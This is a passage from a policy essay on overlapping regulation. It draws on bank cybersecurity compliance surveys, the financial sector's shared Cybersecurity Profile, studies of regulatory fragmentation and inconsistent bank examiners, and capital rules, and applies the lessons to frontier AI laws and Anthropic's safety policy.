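Supporters of regulation can conclude from this that if a voluntary policy helped safety staff win arguments inside Anthropic, a law should help them more, because the chief executive can't repeal it. A tester who wants another week before a launch could say that launching sooner would break the law. On this view, a new rulebook can lead to more work on reducing risk even as it adds paperwork, because it gives the safety team a stronger claim on money and other departments' time.

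Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) reported that when Anthropic published its plan for SB 53, it repeated its argument that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause and published a long explanation. SB 53 gave nobody the power to object. The commitment was part of Anthropic's voluntary policy, and even if it had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a justification.

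A law therefore strengthens a safety team only on the points it covers. The state laws mostly require descriptions and reports, so they mostly help whoever needs those documents finished on time. They could delay a launch until the report on the new model is ready, but they give a tester much less help in arguing that the results in the report are too alarming for a launch, so lawyers may gain more influence than testers do.

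The EU's Code is more useful to a safety team that needs resources, because signatories promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. Leike could have cited a clause like that in 2024, when his team was short of computing power. But the Code doesn't define how much is enough, and a company that favoured its products could probably defend a low figure.

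The size of the penalties also matters. California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. The EU's maximum, 3% of yearly turnover, equals about eleven days of revenue. But Karnofsky's experience suggests that fines may not be the main incentive. He thought most of the old policy's force came from everyone in the company knowing that a goal was public and that the company's leaders supported it. Managers would expect embarrassment and a poor performance review if they missed it. A law with small fines could work similarly at a company whose leaders care about safety, but it would have to rely on the fines if they don't.

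Anthropic also has some unusual internal checks. *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, its October 2026 filing, describes a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect a majority of its board. Under version 3 of the policy, the board and the trust must approve a risk report if the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little risk to what competitors already create. This gives safety staff a route to people who don't profit from a launch. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and says it looks more focused on good governance than on AI safety.

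Other laws could shift more power over launches. Lansing, citing Politico, writes that Anthropic has been promoting a federal bill that would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A safety team that found such a risk could then turn to the government, and the chief executive would no longer make the final decision. But the company would also have more to lose from finding the risk, so the bill could recreate the pressure Karnofsky described unless someone outside the company also ran the tests.

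Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic take the easier step of committing to minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals in its roadmap. That would protect the teams working on those goals from losing resources to product launches or paperwork, provided that the company didn't count compliance officers towards the minimum. If it also published its safety staffing figures every year, outsiders could check whether they fell when a new law took effect.

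## Bank cybersecurity teams and their common questionnaire

Nobody has published how AI safety teams divide their time, but a bank lobby group has asked cybersecurity staff at large American banks how they divide theirs. They answered that compliance took 30 to 50% of a security chief's time and about 70% of the team's. These are probably the most direct figures on how overlapping rules affect a small group of specialists. Banks have also tried a remedy, a shared list of security controls that a bank can fill in once and show to every regulator.

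### Who checks a large bank's security

Three federal agencies supervise the safety of American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Some of their examiners work inside the largest banks all year. *Testimony of Pat Warren* (2024) lists five more authorities with rules on cyber incidents or customers' data, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and New York's Department of Financial Services.

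Suppose a bank makes its staff confirm every login with a code from their phones. A banking agency may ask about this because a break-in could endanger the bank, the SEC because investors could lose money, and a consumer agency because customers' data could leak. The same few people at the bank have to answer each time. Warren told Congress that most of the requirements "are not directly duplicative", since each agency's legal powers differ slightly, but that they apply to the same policies and procedures. These slight differences can make more work than exact repetition would, because staff have to revise their earlier answers to fit each new question.

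In a letter to shareholders, M&T Bank's chief executive said that six agencies had carried out 27 examinations of the bank in 2016, with at least one under way in 50 of the year's 52 weeks. The bank answered about 3,700 requests with more than 325,000 pages, only some of which concerned cybersecurity, because the examinations covered the whole bank. The Bank Policy Institute's *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (2024) quotes the letter.

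Regulators can coordinate, as the three banking agencies did in 2021 when they issued a joint rule on reporting serious computer incidents. A bank can satisfy the rule with a phone call or an email. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute praised it in a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, *Regulatory Harm or Harmonization* (2025). Hogsett sharply criticized the SEC, which requires listed companies to disclose a serious incident publicly within four business days, even if the attack is still going on. Other agencies want confidential reports so that they can warn potential victims before attackers learn what the authorities know. In November 2023, a ransomware gang called AlphV reported its own victim to the SEC to increase the pressure to pay.

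### What the security chiefs reported

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for leading US banks, surveyed their chief information security officers in 2023. The officers reported receiving over 100 requests for information before an average examination and another 75 to 100 during it. About a quarter of the requests duplicated other agencies' requests.

The institute has presented the 70% figure as a minimum at some banks, a typical value and a maximum. Warren testified that "several firms" put their teams' compliance time above 70%, the institute's own paper gives 70% as the general result, and Hogsett's written testimony gives "as much as 70 percent". At Hogsett's hearing, a telecoms lobbyist cited a US Chamber of Commerce briefing and told Congress that redundant or conflicting rules can consume up to 70% of "cybersecurity resources". If that figure came from the bank survey, its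 meaning had changed from the share of staff time spent complying with all rules to the share of total resources consumed by redundant or conflicting ones.

Neither Warren nor Hogsett told Congress how many banks had answered, how the institute chose them, or what counted as compliance. The missing definition matters most. If an examiner finds that former employees can still log in and the security team spends a week closing their accounts, a bank could record that week as compliance, even though the work reduces risk. The 70% probably includes a good deal of this, so it isn't an estimate of mapping work.

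It also doesn't measure how much work overlap adds. Even if a team spent all its compliance time answering requests, and each took equally long, dropping the quarter that are duplicates would only cut compliance from 70% of the team's time to 52.5%. Most of the burden would remain, because it comes from how often and how deeply regulators examine banks. Better coordination might save more than this, since Warren reported that banks could reuse only 30% of their examination documents because of small differences in scope and timing. But the security team at a bank with a single, very demanding regulator could still spend half its time on compliance.

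The survey's best evidence of crowding out is postponed work. Several banks said they had paused or delayed new security projects, or preparations for threats from AI and quantum computers, until they had resolved examiners' findings. Others kept to their schedules, but their staff worked exceptionally long hours and some burned out or left. Both are concrete losses, but counting finished projects would reveal only the delays. Whether the delays made a bank less safe depends on what the examiners found. If they found unreliable backups, for example, the bank should probably fix those before preparing for quantum computers.

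The institute has a clear interest in these results. In the same paper, it argues that the reasons for supervising banks don't justify constant on-site supervision of their computer systems, because a bank bears the cost of a cyberattack itself. I don't find this convincing, since an attack on one large bank can spread to its customers and to other banks. When trade associations including the institute launched their shared list in 2018, an executive of one of them made a similar point, saying that nothing threatened financial stability more than a large cyberattack.

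The paper is more persuasive about what examiners pay attention to. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its investments, had 31 unresolved supervisory findings at the end of 2022. Two former Federal Reserve officials who now work with the institute counted 13 on information technology and security and one on interest rate risk. Critics picked this bank after it failed, and one case can't establish a pattern. But regulators too could miss the largest risk if checking procedures takes up the time they need to look for it.

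### What official reviewers found

A figure in a government report seems to confirm the survey, but it comes from industry. In August 2023 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked the public about duplicated cybersecurity rules and received 86 responses. Its *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) quotes the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body whose policy committee Hogsett co-chaired in 2025, as saying that many financial security chiefs spend 30% to upwards of 50% of their time on compliance. The office noted that its summaries of the responses did not represent its own views. In Nextgov's coverage of the inquiry, *A law directing cyber reg harmonization would ‘help enormously,’ White House official* (2024), the range was instead 30 to 40% of security chiefs' time "doing paperwork".

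Most of the other responses came from companies and trade associations, which nearly all said that compliance drew resources away from security. A few are more informative because they go against the respondent's own interest. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which enforces security standards for the power grid, warned that duplicated requirements could divert effort from security to managing compliance. The Mortgage Bankers Association complained that the state with the strictest data security rules effectively sets them for everyone, which amounts to a common minimum standard.

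Consumer advocates also supported more consistent rules, but for a different reason. EPIC and Consumer Reports' *Comments on Request for Information* (2023) endorsed harmonisation as a way to apply strong baseline protections across all critical industries. Adopting the weakest rule everywhere would save banks just as much paperwork but would defeat that purpose.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has done the most independent work. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) identified 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements, 80 of which require companies to report information to the government. A financial company may have to follow several of 15 rules on reporting incidents, depending on its business. GAO called the rules "potentially" duplicative. It compared their requirements but didn't measure how long compliance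 takes.

GAO relied on discussions with industry to assess the effects on staff. It heard from 12 participants for a report in July 2025 and from seven more for another the following March, also titled *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026). Only one of the seven represented financial services. Several (three or four, in GAO's usage) agreed that overlapping rules take time from securing systems. They also found the impact difficult to estimate. The official reviews therefore confirm that the rules overlap, but the 70% figure still comes only from the banks.

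The government has made little progress in reducing the overlap. CyberScoop reported that the executive branch paused some of its harmonisation work after President Trump ordered a review in March 2025, and that the review was still unfinished in June 2026.

### How 2,300 provisions became 277 statements

By then the banks had long since started harmonising the rules on their own. American Banker's *Bankers to Regulators* reported that their coordinating council had complained to NIST, the US standards agency, about "unique, and often competing, examination questionnaires". In late 2016 a group of banks and trade associations began work on a single questionnaire, which they released in October 2018 as the Cybersecurity Profile. An industry body, the Cyber Risk Institute, now maintains it as a free spreadsheet.

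The group started from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary catalogue of security goals that many industries already used. It gave separate headings to governance and dependence on suppliers, which financial regulators ask about in more detail. It then condensed more than 2,300 regulatory provisions into 277 "diagnostic statements", according to an April 2019 presentation by the American Bankers Association, which had helped to write them. Each statement describes something a bank should do, and the bank records whether it does so and what evidence it has. The current version condenses more than 2,500 provisions into 318 statements.

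The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and its guidelines require banks to protect customers' information. NIST's framework has an item on legal and regulatory requirements, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has a broader goal that covers the same subject. The Profile maps all of these to one of its statements, so the bank answers only once whether its security policies match its legal obligations and whether somebody is clearly responsible for compliance.

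The matching is less tidy when neighbouring statements are included, as in these three rows from a government document that uses the Profile.

| Control | CISA's goals | NIST's framework | The Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security strategy supports the organisation's mission | 1.B | GV.OC-01 | GV.OC-01.01 |
| Security policies match legal duties, with clear responsibility | 1.B | GV.OC-03 | GV.OC-03.01 |
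| Approved policy on customers' privacy | None | GV.OC-03 | GV.OC-03.02 |

CISA's one goal and NIST's item on legal requirements each correspond to two statements in the Profile. A bank can combine detailed answers to satisfy a broad question, but it can't derive several detailed answers from a broad one. A shared list therefore has to be about as detailed as the most detailed rule it covers, or the bank will still need a separate answer for that rule.

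Small banks don't have to complete the whole questionnaire. A bank first answers up to nine questions about how much damage its failure could do, and the answers place it in one of four tiers. In the 2018 version, a bank in the lowest tier then had 136 statements to complete, for a total of 145 questions. The largest banks had to answer only two of the preliminary questions, presumably because those were enough to put them in the top tier, but then had to complete all 277 statements.

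### What the 73% saving counts

The Profile's promoters often cite a 73% reduction in questions. GFMA (2018), a global association of financial trade groups, announced at the launch that a community bank could answer "as much as 73%" fewer questions than on "another widely used diagnostic". The bankers' presentation gives a figure of 49% fewer for the largest banks. Both percentages imply that the other questionnaire had roughly 540 questions. It was probably the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool, which regulators published in 2015.

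The 73% figure compares numbers of questions, for the smallest banks and against one alternative, so it is not a reliable measure of hours saved. If a list replaces four questions about passwords with one, the bank still has to find out the same four facts. The Profile's statement on legal duties comes with nine suggested kinds of evidence, including board reports, committee minutes, organisation charts and proof that staff track changes in the law. Collecting all of this for a single question could take days. Time savings depend more on whether the next regulator will accept the same evidence than on the number of questions.

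### How regulators responded

Regulators responded favourably to the Profile from the beginning. The bankers' presentation quotes an OCC official who said that if the industry adopted the Profile, "that is what we will base our assessments on", and a Federal Reserve official who welcomed information in the Profile's format. The bankers chose these quotations to promote their own product, but regulators later supported it formally. ABA Banking Journal's *FFIEC Statement Supports Industry-Developed Cybersecurity Profile* (2019) reported that in August 2019 the council that coordinates federal and state bank supervisors named the Profile among several standardised tools that banks could use.

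Regulators concede fairly little by accepting the Profile's format. The Office of the National Cyber Director distinguishes harmonisation, in which regulators agree on requirements such as which login checks are good enough, from reciprocity, in which one regulator accepts another's finding that a bank has met the requirement. The Profile helps with harmonisation but gives a bank no right to reciprocity, so an examiner who receives a completed Profile can still ask for login records that another agency has already inspected.

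On August 31, 2025, the supervisors' council retired its own assessment tool, which had competed with the Profile. One participant in GAO's panel had found the tool useful for comparing several frameworks in one place, which is also why banks like the Profile.

On August 24, 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Services* (2026) set out voluntary security goals for the sector, mainly for the companies that supply banks. The industry's coordinating council led the drafting and took the goals entirely from the Profile's lowest tier. A supplier that handles nothing sensitive has 113 controls to aim for, and one that handles sensitive data or supports critical operations has 167. Following the goals does not guarantee compliance with any law.

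These goals could raise standards among companies that no bank regulator examines. Banks can put the controls into their contracts, and a supplier with many bank customers would then get one list instead of a different questionnaire from each bank. It is too early to know whether this will happen. Josh Magri, who heads the Cyber Risk Institute, said on an FS-ISAC podcast (*Josh Magri*) that cloud companies had been reluctant to take on banks' compliance requirements that weren't already in their plans.

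### Whether the list saved time or improved security

If the Profile had cut compliance work substantially, surveys taken after 2018 should show it. They don't.

| Survey | Whose time | Share spent on compliance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Profile | Security chiefs | Nearly 40% | GFMA |
| Before the Profile | Security teams | 40% | FS-ISAC |
| 2023 | Security chiefs | 30 to 50% | Bank Policy Institute |
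| 2023 | Security teams | 70% | Bank Policy Institute |

The first two rows may well come from the same survey, although one source attributes the answer to the chiefs and the other to their teams. Different organisations ran the surveys, probably with different questions and banks, so I wouldn't conclude from these figures that the chiefs' time hardly changed while the teams' compliance work rose by three quarters.

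In another survey, at the end of 2023, the Bank Policy Institute at least asked its members the same questions about 2016 and 2023. Most of its members have over $100 billion in assets. The banks reported that the share of senior executives' time spent on compliance and examiners' demands had risen by 75%, to 42%, which implies 24% in 2016. The share of technology budgets spent on demonstrating compliance or meeting examiners' demands had risen by 40%, to 13%. But the banks were describing 2016 seven years later, to an organisation campaigning against examinations, and the questions covered far more than cybersecurity.

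This doesn't prove that the Profile failed, because regulators issued new rules in the meantime, including the joint notification rule and the SEC's disclosure rule, and compliance time might have risen even more without a shared list. Magri said that thousands of firms use the Profile and that it saves them a huge amount of time, but gave no measurements. Measuring its effect would require comparing similar banks with and without it, or one bank's hours before and after adopting it. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

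The list has also grown. The Treasury's document gives about 200 controls as the baseline for a regulated financial institution and places that baseline in the Profile's lowest tier. (The printed total is 208, but the figures in the row add up to 198.) The smallest banks had 136 statements in 2018. If the counts are comparable, the number that applies to them has grown by nearly half. Some of the additions may be valuable, but it is easy to add an item to a shared list, and every user then has to spend time on it.

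There is even less evidence about the Profile's effect on security. Completing it can expose weaknesses, and in the guide it presented to other bankers in 2019, First United Bank & Trust, a community bank, tells them to draw up plans with deadlines for fixing any gaps they find. But nobody appears to have tested whether banks that use the Profile suffer fewer or less damaging break-ins. In its response to the White House inquiry, the telecoms company Verizon pointed out that using NIST's framework doesn't ensure any particular level of security, since some companies use it thoroughly and others minimally. The same is surely true of the Profile, which is built on that framework.

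### What carries over to AI developers

The mechanism seen at banks applies to AI developers better than the numbers do. Like banks, AI developers depend on a few specialists both to do the work and to explain it to the authorities. But much of the banks' burden comes from examiners who are on site all year and return to the same subject for different agencies. The American frontier AI laws mostly require documents and have no equivalent. Applying the 70% figure to AI safety teams today would almost certainly overstate their burden.

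The banks' experience could become more relevant once Illinois's audits begin or the European Commission starts demanding access to models. It suggests that such checks take up a lot of specialists' time, especially if each authority sends its own people on its own schedule. It would help if authorities that want to inspect AI developers agreed on a shared timetable before they start.

A common list would work best for protecting model weights. Limiting who can copy them, checking logins and watching for intruders are ordinary cybersecurity, so AI developers could borrow many of the banks' statements with little change, and some may have to. The Treasury's 167 controls are meant for suppliers such as developers whose models handle a bank's customer data.

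Tests for dangerous AI abilities are much harder to list than bank security requirements. The banks could condense 2,300 provisions because regulators and security experts already agreed on what most of them were for. Nobody has a comparable list for deciding whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or would itself evade its developer's control. A careful laboratory and a careless one could give the same answer to a statement such as "the developer tests for loss of control." A more precise statement might commit both to a test that researchers will consider inadequate in a year.

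AI developers can also avoid the gap in the banks' evidence. Before the New York and Illinois laws take effect, a developer could start recording the hours its safety staff spend on tests and repairs separately from the hours they spend on filings. It could then see within a year whether the new rules had taken time from the tests.

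## Companies and banks that answer to several regulators

The banks' estimates of their compliance time come from a lobby group, but two academic studies use data that was not collected to support a position on regulation. One finds that companies have higher costs and grow more slowly when several federal agencies regulate the same subjects. The other finds that when a strict supervisor and a lenient one apply the same rules to the same bank, the strict one finds more to criticise. Overlapping regulation can therefore raise costs and still add scrutiny.

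### How to measure regulatory fragmentation

Regulatory fragmentation occurs when several agencies or governments regulate the same subject. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova's *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025) provided the first systematic evidence on how common it is among American federal agencies and what it costs. Their plain-language summary of the paper gives the example of companies' climate disclosures, which both the SEC and the Environmental Protection Agency oversee.

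They began with the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for 1994 to 2019. Agencies use it to publish proposed rules, final rules and notices of things like hearings and enforcement actions. A program grouped words that tend to appear together into 100 topics, such as endangered species and health insurance. For each topic and year, the researchers worked out what share of the words each agency had written, and scored the topic as

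fragmentation = 1 − (the sum of the squared shares)

A topic that only one agency writes about scores 0. The score approaches 1 as more agencies share the topic evenly.

They then ran the same program on the annual reports of publicly traded companies to measure what proportion of each report concerned each topic. A company's score is the average of the topics' scores, weighted by those proportions. Here is an invented example with two topics and three agencies.

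| | Bank lending | Investment funds |
|---|---|---|
| Agency A's share of the words | 50% | 90% |
| Agency B's share | 30% | 10% |
| Agency C's share | 20% | 0% |
| Fragmentation | 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62 | 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18 |

If three quarters of a company's report is about lending and the rest is about funds, the company's score is 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.51. Suppose Agency B then hands all its work on lending to Agency A. Lending's score falls from 0.62 to 0.32 and the company's falls to about 0.29, although the company has done nothing differently. Changes like this let the researchers compare the same company across years.

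Real companies' scores are closer together, with long-run averages ranging from about 0.73 for hospital operators such as HCA to 0.87 for a small bank. Banks write about relatively few topics, but many agencies regulate each one.

The score depends on who wrote the rules and how much they wrote, not on what the rules require. If three agencies have equal shares of a topic, the score is 0.67 whether their rules duplicate or contradict one another.

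### What fragmentation costs companies

In a working-paper version of the study, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) estimated what happens in the year after a company's fragmentation score rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores typically vary. One standard deviation here is only 0.027 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Change in the following year |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs, relative to assets | Up 3.8% of a standard deviation |
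| Productivity | Down 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Profit, relative to assets | Down 4.7 to 5.0% of a standard deviation |
| Sales growth | 4.2% slower |
| Asset growth | 5.7% slower |
| Competitors joining the stock market | 0.67 fewer |
| Competitors leaving the industry | 8.6% more |

These effects look tiny, partly because companies' overheads vary so much for other reasons. The effect in the first row is about $1 a year for every $100 of assets, or $10 million for a company with $1 billion in assets. Overheads include advertising and executives' pay as well as compliance.

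The main difficulty is separating the effect of having several regulators from the effect of having more regulation. The researchers therefore controlled for the number of words in the Federal Register on each company's topics, the number of topics the company deals with, its sales, its profitability and the length of its annual report. They compared each company with itself over time and with others in the same industry in the same year. Fragmentation had a clear relationship with productivity, but the amount of regulation and the number of topics did not.

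Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova's results held when they left out companies that had changed industry or had grown or shrunk by more than 20% in a year. According to their 2026 summary of the published study, which covers 60,573 company-years, they also ran a placebo test that matched companies to topics at random 1,000 times. These checks make a coincidence unlikely, but they can't completely rule out that a company in trouble starts writing more about heavily regulated subjects, which would raise its score just before its profits fall.

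Companies with more fragmented regulation hired more people, and this effect came mainly from new rules. This suggests that they handled at least some of the extra work by adding staff rather than by crowding out existing employees' other work. But the study doesn't identify the new employees' jobs, and hiring is harder where few people have the necessary skills, as in testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

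Having several regulators may also benefit the public by reducing lobbying. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that companies whose regulation was more fragmented spent less on lobbying, and they think this is because it was less clear to companies where to direct their efforts. But some fragmentation may serve agency staff instead, since they also found that staff were more likely to be promoted when their agency moved into topics outside its core expertise.

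The study measures how much fragmentation costs companies but doesn't measure its effect on safety. If a second agency's pollution rule raised a factory's costs by 2% and prevented 50 deaths, the study would record only the costs. It warns against treating its findings as "a conclusive piece of evidence on the efficacy of federal regulations". It also leaves out state and foreign regulators, the ones that matter most for frontier AI.

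### Redundant rules and inconsistent ones

Overlapping rules can be redundant or inconsistent. If two agencies each require a form with the same figures on a factory's pollution, the second form is redundant. If one agency wants metric units and the other imperial, the forms are also mildly inconsistent.

To separate the two, the researchers looked at documents that agencies wrote together, since agencies that have agreed on a text are unlikely to contradict each other in it. They picked out topics on which most documents were joint, and companies whose annual reports were mostly about those topics. If inconsistency adds to the burden of fragmentation, that burden should be lighter for these companies.

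It did for nearly all the outcomes they examined. In the working paper, the effect of fragmentation on overheads was about a fifth smaller for these companies (0.432) than for the others (0.545). In the published study, Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the burden comes from redundancy and, "more prominently", from inconsistency.

The overhead figures support that ranking less strongly than they may seem to. If the joint topics contained no inconsistency, redundancy alone would account for about four fifths of the extra overhead. That share is surely too high, because the companies in this group also had to follow some rules that agencies wrote separately. The comparison is better evidence that coordination reduces the overhead from overlap than that redundancy adds little. The three banking agencies' joint rule on reporting computer incidents should help, while overlap with the SEC's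 separate disclosure rule should cost more.

### When state and federal examiners take turns

American banks can get their licence, called a charter, from either a state or the federal government. A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Both used to examine the bank every year. Congress passed the Riegle Act in 1994 partly to reduce this duplication, and since then the two have generally taken turns, with one exam every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks.

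Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to test whether the two kinds of examiner apply identical rules in the same way. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (healthy) to 5 (in severe trouble). A worse rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and make it harder for the bank to get a merger approved.

It is normally hard to tell whether one supervisor is stricter than another, because banks can choose between them. If banks under a lenient supervisor failed more often, that might be because weak banks had chosen it. The rotation largely removes this problem, because state and federal examiners alternate on a fixed schedule. A bank that has a state examination in 2001 has a federal one in 2002, whether or not its loans have gone bad. Over many banks and years, banks should be no weaker when federal examiners arrive than when state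 examiners do. If the same banks still get worse ratings in federal years, the difference must come from the examiners.

The study covers 1996 to 2010 and includes only banks rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination, since others don't take part in the rotation.

| Change in rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades at Federal Reserve members | 73% | 27% |
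| Downgrades at other state banks | 60% | 40% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. The overall ratio is closer to 1.6 to 1, though it is nearly 3 to 1 at banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. State examiners reversed some of the downgrades at the next examination, so the average bank's rating repeatedly rose and fell.

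Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made less profit under federal examiners, but they didn't lend less. Some began to adjust their books in the two quarters before the federal examiners were due. If that preparation improved their ratings, the true difference between the examiners is larger than the table shows.

### Whether the stricter examiners were right

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) objected strongly to an early draft of the study. It argued that the researchers had misunderstood how supervision works, because state and federal examiners share information, take part in many of each other's examinations and discuss the final rating. It also rejected what it saw as the researchers' presumption that the harsher rating must be right. For example, a state examiner may know that a local employer is about to reopen, while a federal examiner sees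 only a bank with many late payments. CSBS thought the "productive tension" between the two was good for the financial system.

CSBS represents the officials the study criticised. Its first objection doesn't explain the results, because cooperation between examiners should make their ratings more similar, and the ratings still differed. Its second objection, that a federal agency could be too harsh, is stronger. CSBS pointed out that no supervisor had classed the largest banks that needed rescuing in 2008 as problem banks.

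Agarwal and colleagues tried to settle this by looking at what happened to the banks. In states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% larger. A bank whose federal ratings had been harsher than its state ratings by an extra standard deviation was also 40% more likely to end up on the list of problem banks later. This suggests that federal examiners had often noticed real problems and that state leniency had delayed a response.

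But a weak local economy could cause both bank failures and leniency. State examiners were about 50% more lenient, relative to federal ones, when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, apparently because they wanted to protect local jobs and lending. They were also more lenient in states that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners. The study found no sign that examiners were lenient because they hoped the banks would hire them.

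Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove leniency caused the bank failures, and that the best number of failures isn't zero. They also softened their main claim. In 2013 they wrote that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" the effectiveness of regulation, but they changed this to "may adversely impact" in the 2014 abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators*.

### What a second supervisor adds

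The start of the rotation shows what happens when two supervisors stop duplicating each other's work. Before it, both examined each state bank every year. Afterwards, the stricter one examined it half as often. Agarwal and colleagues compared state banks with similar federally chartered banks, whose supervision had stayed much the same, over the two years before and after the change.

The change lowered the state banks' running costs relative to their income, as Congress wanted. But their ratings also became more favourable, they held slightly less capital and they reported fewer bad loans. Their loans are very unlikely to have improved just because fewer examiners were looking at them. Removing the second examination made supervision more lenient, even though that examination had seemed redundant because it applied the same rules to the same bank.

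The benefit came from the stricter examiner, not from having two examiners. A lenient state exam would probably have added little scrutiny for a bank that federal examiners already visited every year. Under the rotation, the lenient examiner could even raise a rating that the strict one had lowered.

If the first authority enforces its rules weakly, a second authority with exactly the same rules can still change what companies do. Comparing the texts of two rulebooks therefore isn't enough to tell whether the second is redundant.

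### What banks plan to do as federal demands ease

If overlapping demands take effort away from more valuable work, that effort should return to it when the demands ease. Demands on American banks are now easing because federal regulators have cut back their attention to non-financial risks. In *The 2026 ProSight Compliance Outlook Survey*, Devlin and Knox (2026) asked 150 people responsible for compliance at American and Canadian financial institutions about their plans. ProSight, an industry association that provides training and tools to banks, ran the survey in the first three months of 2026.

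Of the respondents, 93% agreed that their institution was likely to focus its compliance work on material financial risks and move away from "box-checking" and pro-forma documentation. This is weak evidence that effort is moving from documentation to reducing risk, because the respondents were describing intentions and few executives would tell a survey that they planned to continue box-checking. The question also grouped box-checking with "process-based control of non-financial risks". Those risks include cyberattacks, so a bank that moved away from both could become less safe.

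Most respondents (76%) expected the current federal approach to increase their compliance budgets over the next three years, and only 6% expected a decrease. One reason is that states are adding their own rules. A respondent at a bank in California wrote, "We assume that the state will offset any decreases in federal compliance drag." Also, 55% saw the federal change as temporary, which gives them a reason to keep their records in case a later administration asks for them.

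Smaller banks expected less relief from the federal approach. Half the respondents at institutions with more than $25 billion in assets thought it would mainly create opportunities, compared with 27% at smaller ones. The survey described those opportunities as streamlining compliance and freeing resources for "value-add activities", which could as easily mean new products as better risk management.

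The survey's only questions about past changes concerned budgets. Between 2025 and 2026, 54% of respondents increased their compliance budget for electronic transactions by 5% or more. Larger institutions were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to report an increase of that size for digital assets such as cryptocurrency (49% against 22%). Respondents linked much of this spending to fraud and new technology, so it may well include work that reduces risk. But the survey didn't ask how staff divided their hours, so it can't show whether any time has moved from documentation to managing risks.

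### Copied laws and separate enforcers

The fragmentation study suggests that duplicated safety frameworks should cost AI developers less than conflicting definitions. The states' framework duties are nearly identical, while American and European definitions of an incident differ. Differing reporting deadlines are a smaller problem than differing definitions, because a company can meet them all by meeting the shortest one.

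Agencies that write a rule together can also change it together, but the three states with copied laws can change theirs separately. A developer therefore has to keep watching all three states even while the laws match.

The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to frontier AI. The study covers companies of every kind under dozens of federal agencies, and it measures overheads, not safety specialists' time. Its finding that fragmentation keeps out new competitors may also apply less to frontier AI, because the state laws exempt most startups from their heaviest duties.

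The supervision study is a reason to think the New York and Illinois laws do more than duplicate California's. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California would lose the most jobs and tax revenue if the companies struggled. If its officials behave like state bank examiners, they will be most lenient in a downturn, when competition may tempt developers to cut corners. New York and Illinois have less at stake. They also act alongside California instead of taking turns with it, so a lenient decision in California can't cancel a New York fine.

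But besides receiving the same paperwork, federal bank examiners reviewed the bank's loans, met its managers and could demand changes. New York's office may read the same incident report more sceptically than California's, but it would still rely on the developer's description of what happened. The European Commission can demand access to the model itself, so it is much better placed to act as the stricter second supervisor.

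## Bank capital rules stacked on one another

A second supervisor can add scrutiny even when it applies the same rules as the first. Bank capital is a test case for whether different rules on the same subject can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Since the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators have applied several capital requirements to the same balance sheet, and in 2025 and 2026 they began removing some of the overlap.

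### Three requirements on one balance sheet

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors or lenders. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 has 5 of capital, so it can lose 5 and still repay everyone. Owners often prefer to have less capital at stake, partly because deposit insurance and government rescues shift some of the losses to others.

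Before the crisis, as Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) explain, regulators relied heavily on the risk-weighted ratio:

risk-weighted ratio = capital / (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Each A is the value of a group of assets, and each w is that group's risk weight, which is higher for riskier assets. A government bond might have a weight of 0% and a business loan 100%.

The leverage ratio ignores risk:

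leverage ratio = capital / total exposure

A bank's total exposure is all its assets plus some commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. According to the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), the banking agencies adopted a rule in 2014 under which the largest American banking groups would need capital equal to 5% of their total exposure to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. The insured banks they owned would need 6% to count as well capitalised.

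In the stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates what each large bank would lose in an imagined severe recession and looks at what would be left. In simplified form:

stressed ratio = (capital − projected losses) / risk-weighted assets

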